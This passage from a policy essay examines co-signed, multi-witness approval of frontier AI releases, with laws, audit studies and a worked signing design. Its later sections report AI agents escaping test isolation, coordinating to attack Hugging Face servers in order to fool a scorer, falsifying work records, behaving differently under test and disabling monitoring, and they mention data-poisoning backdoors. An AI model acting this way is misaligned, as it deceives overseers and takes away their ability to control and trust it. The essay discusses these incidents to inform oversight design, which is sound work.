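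The memo doesn't choose between the two, and it gives no procedure for appeals. It lists requirements for a law but doesn't draft one. In response to fears of a government veto, the memo argues that the Fable 5 shutdown showed one already exists, and that a written process would at least make it predictable.

### What California and the European Union already require

California came close to adopting a stricter rule in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have required outside auditing of developers' safety measures before release and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

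The law California passed instead, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require the developer to hire any, and the state does not approve releases. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

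A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing firmer rules, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical. It argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Nobody outside a company has to check a published account that is wrong but plausible.

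The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on outside auditing, including requirements that a developer obtain certification "or other approval" as a condition of release. California could not then require witnesses' signatures for a release, even if Congress required none.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives developers one way to comply with it. The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each serious risk, in addition to running their own tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

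The developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

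The developer appoints the evaluators and still decides whether to release the model. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model but does not have to wait for approval. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, including by fining a developer or requiring it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can challenge such decisions in the EU's courts.

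### One gatekeeper, or a choice of several

| | Who reviews | Who appoints and pays | Can the reviewer stop a release? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's plan | One standards body | Mostly industry money; appointments left open | Not at first; later, a model must pass | None described |
| FRONTIER Act | An IVO for each of the largest developers | The developer | No, but the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Hearing, then federal court |
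| Third Way's memo | CAISI or IVOs | Congress funds CAISI; developers pay IVOs | Yes | No procedure given |
| SB 53 | Any assessors the developer uses | The developer | No | No veto to appeal |
| EU code | Outside evaluators | The developer | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | EU courts |

Hassabis's plan, Amodei's agency and the CAISI version of Sexton's proposal each give one body the veto. If that body misses a danger, no other outside body has to approve the release, and if it refuses for a bad reason, the developer cannot seek approval elsewhere. IVOs avoid relying on a single body by letting developers choose among several licensed companies, but that choice creates a different weakness.

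Suppose each of five reviewers has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous model. A single gatekeeper would approve it 20 percent of the time. If the developer needed only one approval and could try all five reviewers, the chance of approval would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If three of the five had to approve, the chance would be about 6 percent.

A three-of-five rule would also block fewer safe models than a single reviewer would. If each reviewer wrongly refused a safe model 20 percent of the time, at least three would do so only about 6 percent of the time. These gains disappear if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, and having the same customer is one reason they might.

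The FRONTIER Act makes this kind of shopping harder than in the example, because an IVO works with a developer continuously and sends every report to the government. A developer could still favor a lenient IVO when signing the contract. IVOs may also subcontract parts of an assessment, so two competing IVOs could rely on the same laboratory.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar arrangement for industrial pollution. Many plants had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 plants and assigned about half of them, at random, to new rules:

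- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (the soot and dust from their chimneys), when about 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, so honest error is an unlikely explanation.

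The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

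This is good evidence against letting an AI developer choose and pay its own witnesses. It also suggests that requiring more signatures would not solve the problem. If a Gujarat plant had hired five auditors under the old rules, all five would have wanted its business the next year, and a false report could easily have collected three of their signatures.

The remedies could carry over in part. A central pool funded by a levy on AI developers could pay reviewers without giving any one company power over its reviewer. Hassabis's standards body would have this advantage. The FRONTIER Act's closest equivalent to a back-check is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the bill does not require such assessments or require a different IVO to do them.

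The experiment is a limited guide to AI. The four changes were made together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, but only a handful of organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and some lack the skills for particular risks. Most importantly, a back-check can repeat a measurement of a chimney's emissions or a model's hacking ability, but it can't verify a judgment that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

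An opinion piece on the bill, *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), adds that verification needs records made at the time, because without them oversight begins too late. The Gujarat engineers had to return soon after each audit for a similar reason. An AI witness would need to preserve the exact model, prompts and settings it tested so that someone else could repeat the tests.

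### The case against requiring approval

Opponents of approval rules can point to the same measurement problem. Suppose two reviewers agree that a model would bring $1 billion in benefits and that the worst accident would cost $100 billion, but one puts the chance of that accident at 0.1 percent and the other at 5 percent. The expected loss is $100 million by the first estimate and $5 billion by the second, so the model would pass the FRONTIER Act's standard under one reviewer and fail under the other. No existing test can show which estimate is right, so a veto would make one reviewer's guess legally binding.

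In response, Hassabis proposes delaying the veto until the tests have been shown to work, updating them perhaps every quarter, and keeping some of them secret so that developers cannot train models to pass. Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and therefore wants decisions to be temporary and oversight to continue after release. These replies are reasonable for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where testers can measure at least part of the danger. They are less convincing for loss of control, because the models a test was meant for might arrive before anyone could show that the test works.

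Opponents can more easily measure the harm from delay. Sexton acknowledges that developers release models every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years. During a long review, hospitals, programmers and the people who defend computer systems would go without a better model. A fixed deadline would limit this harm. Thirty days is about the same as the 20 business days that the EU code describes as appropriate for most evaluations, and some of that time could overlap with the developer's own testing.

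A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer misses it. If silence counts as approval, an underfunded reviewer will let models through unexamined, and if it counts as refusal, the same reviewer will delay safe models. Neither Hassabis's essay nor Sexton's memo specifies which rule would apply.

A regulator can also be captured, meaning it comes to serve the companies it regulates or the politicians who control it. The head of a leading developer wrote the plan for the standards body, and in June OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Large companies can afford tests that would ruin a small competitor, and their staff know more about the models than almost anyone the regulator could hire.

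Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and put independent experts on the board, and the FRONTIER Act applies its IVO rules only to the largest developers. These exemptions protect start-ups and universities but do little to stop the biggest companies from shaping the tests they must pass. The Council on Foreign Relations still considers a FINRA-style body that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission potentially reasonable, and argues that choosing the institution's form was never the hard part.

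A release veto may also come too late or reach too few models. A company can use a dangerous model internally for months before asking to release it. The FRONTIER Act goes further than a pre-release test because its IVOs would assess internal use and the Secretary could suspend it. Foreign downloadable models are harder to control. Hassabis would apply the American test to them too, but a model that failed would still be available on servers abroad, and anyone in the United States who obtained the weights could run it.

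## A worked design for a model release

The design below illustrates how several independent bodies could jointly approve a release. No developer or regulator has adopted it, and other thresholds and deadlines would be defensible. In the example, a developer wants to offer a new frontier model, Model M, to the public as a hosted service.

### The release manifest

Everyone who approves Model M signs the same release manifest:

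| Field | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|
| Weights | The hash of every weights file and of the software that runs them |
| System prompt | The hash of the text, with blanks for details such as the date |
| Safeguards | Hashes of the filters that block dangerous requests, and their settings |
| Test reports | The hash of each report, and of the exact version each one covers |
| Permitted access | A hosted service for the general public, with no downloads |
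| Expiry date | Six months after release |

The developer could build this on an existing standard. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model and covers the whole list with one signature. The signature is stored in a separate file, so several organizations could sign the same list without altering the model. NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its own catalog this way.

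The format reserves a section for extra details, but software did not yet support it in June 2025. The developer could instead write the permitted access and expiry date in a text file and add that file to the list. The format also covers only stored files, which is a larger gap. Sharif points out in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that such signatures do not cover a service's answers. Testing the service doesn't close this gap because, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), attacking a model in tests can't show which version is running. Model M's servers would therefore also need hardware attestation.

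An expiry date has little effect once users have downloaded the weights, and they may be able to remove the safeguards. For a release with downloadable weights, the test reports should therefore cover the model without its safeguards, and the witnesses could require several months of hosted service before the weights are released.

### Who signs, and what they assert

Three of five named officers at the developer sign first. The five could be the chief executive, the general counsel, and the heads of research, safety and security. By signing, each officer asserts that the manifest is accurate and that they know of no important test result missing from it.

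Four of five witnesses must then sign:

- a national agency, which can use classified information
- a foreign institute with its own test questions
- an independent evaluator that studies whether models deceive people or escape control
- an accredited auditor, which checks records and procedures
- a security laboratory, which tries to defeat the safeguards

A central pool pays any fees, so no witness depends on the developer for income. Four of the five witnesses must sign, which is also the threshold CHAINIAC's rule gives for a group of this size. Any two witnesses can therefore block a release by refusing to sign.

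This creates a problem if the witnesses specialize too much. If only the security laboratory tests the safeguards, it can find a serious weakness, refuse to sign and lose the vote 4–1. At least two witnesses should therefore examine every serious risk and share their findings before anyone signs. Suppose each of two witnesses has an independent 30 percent chance of missing a flaw. If they don't share their findings, both must find the flaw to block the release, which happens 49 percent of the time. If they do share, and one witness's evidence convinces the other, they block it 91 percent of the time.

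Each witness signs two statements, each with its own signing policy. The first covers checkable conditions: "The model we tested is the one in this manifest, the required test reports are complete, and the servers we inspected run the listed software." Four witnesses must confirm this, and no witness may report an unexplained mismatch. If one witness gets a different hash, the release stops until the witnesses find the cause, even if the other four agree.

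The second statement is a judgment: "On the evidence listed, we consider the remaining risk of this release acceptable until the expiry date." Four signatures are enough here because careful experts can disagree. A single dissenting witness can't stop the release but must publish its reasons.

### Substitutes for verified builds

Witnesses can't rebuild Model M the way CHAINIAC's build verifiers rebuild a program, because a second training run would cost about as much as the first and would probably produce different weights.

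The weights would differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, since each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI chips do many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary between machines. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the resulting small rounding differences can build up over a training run and change the final weights.

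Engineers can fix the order, but doing so makes training less efficient. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Training took about five times as much computing as usual. Making results repeatable only on the same kind of hardware adds less computing, although *DASH* (2026) reports that it can still cut training speed by up to 37.9 percent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made training fully repeatable for its V4 model, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). But a witness who wanted to repeat the training would still have to pay for a whole run.

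A signed training record is the closest substitute. The developer commits to the starting weights and the order of the training data, then records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step. Witnesses choose some steps at random and repeat them. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a few steps from a known starting point are repeatable apart from tiny rounding differences, even though two full runs from different random starts are not.

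In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a record of this kind on models with up to 2 billion weights. Training the largest took at most 19% longer than usual. To keep overhead low, they rely on a disguised program that the developer must be unable to alter or imitate, which is a strong assumption when the developer controls the machines.

Random checks are also much better at exposing frequent cheating than rare cheating. If witnesses repeat 1 percent of the steps, a developer that used undeclared data in 300 steps has a roughly 5 percent chance of escaping detection (0.99³⁰⁰). If it used such data in only one step, the chance is 99 percent. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, and they published their full data set so that volunteers could together check every step. Model M's developer would probably not publish its data.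 Even a perfect record would show only how the developer trained the model, and the witnesses would still have to determine whether it was dangerous.

Attested evaluation runs can show whether a test result belongs to the released model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the developer and the auditor send encrypted files to a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read. The enclave hashes the model, the test program and the questions, runs the test, and issues a signed statement linking those hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log, and users can later check that they are talking to the model that received that score.

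Their prototype ran a compressed version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Producing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They expected a version for secure graphics chips to have as little as a fivefold overhead.

Trask, Messing and colleagues have since tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in the enclave of an NVIDIA H100 chip (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). One test used questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and another used questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. The enclave was designed to hide the questions from Google and the weights from the testers. Hiding the questions would help witnesses, because a secret test becomes much less useful once a developer can train on its questions.

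The method is not ready for Model M. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one chip, while a frontier model needs many. Outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than the cost of computing did. Hosting services would also have to change, since *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested runs of the models it hosts.

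For now, the most practical substitute is to have the witnesses rerun the tests. Their scores will vary even if everyone is honest. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites measurements in which one model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the number and type of chips and how many requests they handled at once. The manifest should therefore state how much each score may differ before it counts as a mismatch. The witnesses could also use software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version reduced speed by about 62 percent and a later one by about 34 percent.

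For Model M, at least two witnesses would repeat the tests for each serious risk. They would use enclaves where the hardware supported them, and the auditor would check a random sample of the training record. None of these methods can reveal a danger that the tests don't cover, or show that the model did its best on the tests.

### How often five witnesses would be wrong

Suppose Model M has a dangerous flaw, and each witness has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least four miss it and sign is

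5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percent. Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that all five share, such as a standard test that can't detect the flaw. All five then miss the flaw together 20 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent of cases, each misses it with a probability of 0.125, which keeps the individual error rate at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance of approval becomes

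0.2 + 0.8[5(0.125)⁴(0.875) + (0.125)⁵] ≈ 0.201

or 20.1 percent. Each witness is exactly as good as before, but the group is more than six times as likely to approve the flawed model.

Witnesses can also refuse a sound model by mistake. If each does so 10 percent of the time, independently, other thresholds compare as follows:

| Signatures required | Flawed model passes, independent errors | Flawed model passes, shared blind spot | Sound model blocked |
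|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 21.3% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 20.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 41.0% |

If the witnesses' errors are independent, requiring four signatures instead of three prevents most of the false approvals. If the witnesses share the blind spot, requiring all five signatures barely helps, and it blocks 41 percent of sound models. Choosing witnesses who don't all share the blind spot works better than requiring more signatures. If two of the five don't share it but are otherwise no better than the rest, a 4-of-5 rule passes the flawed model about 10.6 percent of the time, roughly half as often as when all five share it.

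### Evidence that separate reviewers share mistakes

The size of the blind spot in this example is invented, but experiments have found that people who work separately often make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another.

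Each version then ran the same million test cases. More than one version failed on 1,255 of them, compared with the roughly 126 that the versions' individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed together. About half of the faults involved two or more versions. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers. Using two universities did not prevent shared faults. The ones Knight and Leveson first analyzed all affected versions from both universities.

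*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* gives a milder result. Among 20 programs, less than 12 percent of the 61 faults showed any correlation, and ordinary testing would have exposed most of the shared ones. The two difficult shared faults came from ambiguities in the specification. Similarly, a poorly defined dangerous capability in the standard for Model M could lead five careful witnesses to make the same mistake. Small differences in working conditions may not do much to prevent shared mistakes either, according to Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990).

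Language models add another source of shared error, because evaluators often use them to grade other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

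Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Two witnesses that used different companies' models as graders could therefore still miss the same dangerous answers.

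Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Five judges were equivalent to about 1.96 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02 percent expected of independent judges. If the errors of Model M's witnesses were as correlated, the blind spot in the earlier example would be about 14 points instead of 20, and a 4-of-5 rule would pass the flawed model about 15 percent of the time.

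These studies used short questions, and many of the models are now old. Human witnesses who investigate a model for weeks may be more independent. In Kohli's data, ten people's answers were worth between four and six independent votes. But swapping one grading model for another is unlikely to be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that shared errors persisted among judges from different model families and with different instructions.

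A lone dissenter can also be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 percent and at least one model was correct on 98.4 percent. Model M's witnesses should therefore investigate an objection before outvoting it. Each witness would also disclose its test questions, grading models and laboratories, and at least two witnesses that share none of these would have to examine each serious risk.

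### Deadlines, silence and refusals

The witnesses have 20 business days, as in the European Union's code:

1. Three officers sign the manifest and give the witnesses access. Each witness signs a receipt when its access works, and the clock starts when all five have signed.
2. For 15 days, the witnesses test the model separately. Each then publishes the hash of its findings before seeing anyone else's, so that it can't quietly change them to match.
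3. For the last five days, they compare findings and repeat the most worrying tests. Each then signs or refuses.
4. The developer may release the model three days after the fourth signature, which leaves time for someone to notice a mistake.

The developer can't change the manifest during this period without restarting the clock.

A witness's silence never counts as approval, and the threshold stays at four even if a witness drops out, so nobody can make approval easier by keeping a strict witness away. But two silent witnesses could then block a sound model, so the signing policy names an alternate for each seat in advance. If a witness misses the deadline, its alternate has 10 more days. The alternate also steps in if a government blocks a witness's access, as the United States tried to do with the British institute in September 2026. If the developer withholds access, the clock doesn't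 start and no alternate steps in, so the developer can't use delay to swap a strict witness for a lenient one.

A witness that refuses to sign must state in writing which condition failed or which risk it considers too high, what evidence it relied on, and what would change its mind. A witness that ran out of time says that instead, so nobody mistakes its missing signature for a warning. The public version can omit dangerous details, but the other witnesses see the full text.

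The developer can appeal to a panel of three experts who took no part in the review. If the dispute concerns a checkable condition, the panel repeats the check and decides within five days. If it concerns a judgment, the panel asks only whether the witness applied the published criteria and considered the evidence. A refusal that fails this test goes to the witness's alternate for a fresh decision. The panel can't approve the model itself, since that would give it the power to overrule all five witnesses.

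### Urgent fixes

A developer that discovers an attack can't wait 20 days, so it may act without new signatures to shut the service down, block more kinds of requests, or return to an earlier approved version that has not expired. Anthropic's new filter for Claude Fable 5 could have gone live under this rule because it only blocked more requests. The developer logs the change within a day, and the witnesses check afterwards that it was a restriction.

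Other repairs may require new weights or a looser safeguard, for example when a filter is blocking hospital staff. For these repairs, the threshold can depend on the situation, as Syta and colleagues suggest for software updates. Three officers and two witnesses can approve an urgent fix for seven days, after which the developer must return to the previous version unless four witnesses have signed. The fix can't add abilities or widen access, and the rule doesn't apply to downloadable weights.

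The developer must not choose the two witnesses. If each witness has an independent 30 percent chance of missing a flaw in the fix, two witnesses on a fixed rota will both miss it 9 percent of the time. If the developer could ask all five and use any two signatures, the chance of a flawed fix being approved would rise to about 47 percent, because only two of the five would need to miss the flaw.

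### Changing witnesses and withdrawing approval

An appointing body independent of the developer chooses the witnesses for five-year terms that end in different years. It can remove a witness early only for a listed reason, such as a conflict of interest or repeated missed deadlines, and must publish its explanation. It can't remove a witness during a review unless someone has stolen the witness's key. In that case, the witness gets a new key after the other four confirm its identity, and the old key's signatures on any pending release no longer count.

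Any witness that learns of a new danger can publish a signed warning, and the developer has two days to reply. Two witnesses can suspend the hosted service for seven days. It then resumes unless at least three confirm in writing that the model no longer meets the conditions for approval. Blocking a launch takes only two witnesses, but keeping the service down takes three because people may already depend on it. If the servers are running something other than the approved version, the service stays down until the developer corrects this, regardless of how the witnesses vote.

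Approval also ends on the expiry date unless four witnesses renew it. They begin the review 30 business days before that date. If one of them is late, the old approval continues for up to 14 days so that a missed deadline doesn't cut off users of a working model. Two written refusals end the extension immediately.

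## Which failures co-signing would prevent, and which it would not

The design for Model M adds several signers inside the developer and several witnesses outside it. Comparing three arrangements shows what each group contributes. In the first, one person at the developer holds the only release key. In the second, three of five officers must sign. In the third, four of five witnesses must also sign. All three depend on an enforcement point that rejects unsigned models.

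### Stolen keys and people acting alone

A thief with the only release key can release anything. If thieves have an independent 5 percent chance of getting each key, as in earlier examples, requiring signatures from three of five officers reduces the risk from 5 percent to about 1 in 860. Also requiring four of five witnesses reduces it to about 1 in 29 million. The true risk would be higher, because one weakness can yield several signatures at once, as it did at Ronin and Bybit. These figures also leave out the benefit of witnesses testing a model for weeks before signing, during which the developer would probably hear about a release it had never proposed.

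An insider can also misuse legitimate access. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI found that someone had changed Grok's system prompt on May 14 to direct its answers on a political topic, according to IT-Online. The company admitted that the change bypassed its code review (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). It had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025).

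xAI already had a rule that someone should review prompt changes, but its systems let a person get around the rule. Signatures from three officers would have prevented this if Grok's servers had refused to load any prompt without them. Outside witnesses would have added little protection against a rogue employee. They matter more when the person acting alone is a chief executive who can dismiss the other officers, or a partner with its own copy of the model, as Microsoft had in India.

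After the incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts and invited the public to comment on changes. Outsiders can now spot a strange instruction in the published text, but they would need attestation from the servers to know whether Grok is using that text.

### Switched models and secret variants

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, in April 2025. A different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation and the public could not download, had done well on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The leaderboard's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

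In Meta's defense, its Llama 4 entry had "Experimental" in its name, and the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customized models (heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). More signatures from inside Meta might not have helped, since the company knew which version it had submitted. A witness comparing the hashes of the tested and released models would have seen that they were different files. The same comparison would work for a safety test, where a mismatch could be much more serious than a misleading rank.

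Matching hashes don't show whether a developer tested many versions and reported only the luckiest result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. The leaderboard let some developers keep the scores of unsuccessful variants private.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will average about 20 points above the variants' true level. If the developer releases the winning variant, its hash will match the test report, but the score will still be misleading. A witness can correct this by retesting the winner, because the new score doesn't depend on the earlier luck. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score. A release manifest could similarly list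 every version run on each test.

A developer might also give a secret variant to chosen users, for example because a court has ordered it to spy on them. CHAINIAC's public log guards against this in software updates. Nikitin and colleagues argue that the log also protects developers, because attackers who want secrecy have less reason to coerce them if the variant is likely to be exposed.

If a court orders a company to serve some users a different model, extra signatures inside the company offer little protection, because the court can order all the officers to cooperate. With independent witnesses, users' devices could refuse to connect to any server whose software did not match a co-signed manifest. However, a single approved model can still treat people differently. Its system prompt might contain special instructions for users in one country, or someone might have trained it to behave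 differently when given a secret phrase. The witnesses would have to look for such differences before they signed.

### Mistakes that witnesses must find for themselves

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

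OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, but pressure to launch would make this kind of mistake more likely. A few testers' vague doubts are a hard reason to delay a product when all the test results look good. Three officers reading the same results would probably have approved the update, and so would witnesses who checked only that the hashes matched and the required tests were complete. To stop the update, a witness would have needed to test for sycophancy or take the testers' doubts seriously, and then persuade a second witness to refuse as well.

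The signing policy would also have to cover updates like this one. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Reviewing them at 20 business days each would take 100 business days, about two-fifths of a working year, for one model. Witnesses would probably need a shorter process for updates, which would leave them less time to notice an unfamiliar problem.

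Co-signing may not reliably catch weak safeguards. Officers who all rely on the same internal tests can miss the same gap. A witness that runs its own attacks on the safeguards might find the gap, but it might also fail, as the outside testers of Claude Fable 5 did before Amazon's researchers succeeded.

The witness has to test the service as users will receive it, because the software around a model can greatly change its behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports an experiment on how readily a model would attack computer infrastructure during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Testing only the bare model could therefore make the public service look far more dangerous than it is. The bare model still needs testing, because tests of the service would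 not show what the model might do if someone removed those protections.

Some models also behave differently because they know they are being tested. OpenAI found models reasoning about how the hacking test would grade them, and some tried to falsify records of their work. About 7 percent of the transcripts that outside investigators examined contained falsified outputs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes these as small, easily noticed trials and reports that the models rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

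A witness should therefore keep its records where the model can't change them, and make some tests look like ordinary use. If a model can recognize all the witnesses' tests, it might behave well on all of them. Requiring more signatures would then help very little, as with the shared blind spot in the Model M example.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face's servers. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

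Co-signing would not have prevented the attack, because the attack did not come from a public release. The model most responsible was a research prototype "never intended for public release", according to OpenAI (2026). Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. OpenAI had scheduled that model's public launch for July 9, during the period METR studied, but the agents ran with weaker safeguards than the public service, so a witness's approval of the service would not have covered this use.

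Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack, because the reporting duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this type of safety evaluation (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

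A developer could extend co-signing to dangerous tests by requiring several signatures before one begins. Witnesses could not have approved every run in this evaluation, because OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. They could have inspected the isolated test environment beforehand, but they might have missed the flaws that let the agents escape, since OpenAI had tested the environment and nobody had known about them.

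Continuous monitoring would probably have helped more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for tests that give its more capable models access to tools, and is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart. By August, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not need an outside body's approval for the test and does not need it for the restart.

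A release rule also doesn't cover everyday use by the developer's staff. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Strict release rules could even increase this risk. If approval takes a month, only the developer can use the model during that time, and a company that expects a refusal might keep its strongest model for internal work.

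### Copies and developers beyond the rule's reach

Co-signing would not stop someone who steals a model's weights from running them on a computer that doesn't check for signatures. Requiring several people to authorize access to the weights would protect against theft better than any rule about release. Giving each witness a copy of the weights could make theft easier, so witnesses should normally test the model on machines the developer has secured.

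Signatures also can't stop people from removing the safeguards from published weights. Witnesses can only try to anticipate such changes before publication, for example by training the model to ignore its safeguards and then testing what it can do.

The rule also has no effect on developers that don't have to follow it, such as those in other countries. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those seen in the July attack.

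The table summarizes how far each arrangement would prevent these failures:

| Failure | One signature | Three of five officers | Officers and four of five witnesses | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen release key | No | Usually | Almost always | Signers keep their keys separately |
| Employee acting alone | Not if the employee has the key | Yes | Yes | Servers reject unsigned changes |
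| Chief executive acting alone | No | Unreliable | Yes | The executive can't replace witnesses or bypass the check |
| Released model differs from the tested one | No | Sometimes | Yes | Witnesses obtain both hashes themselves |
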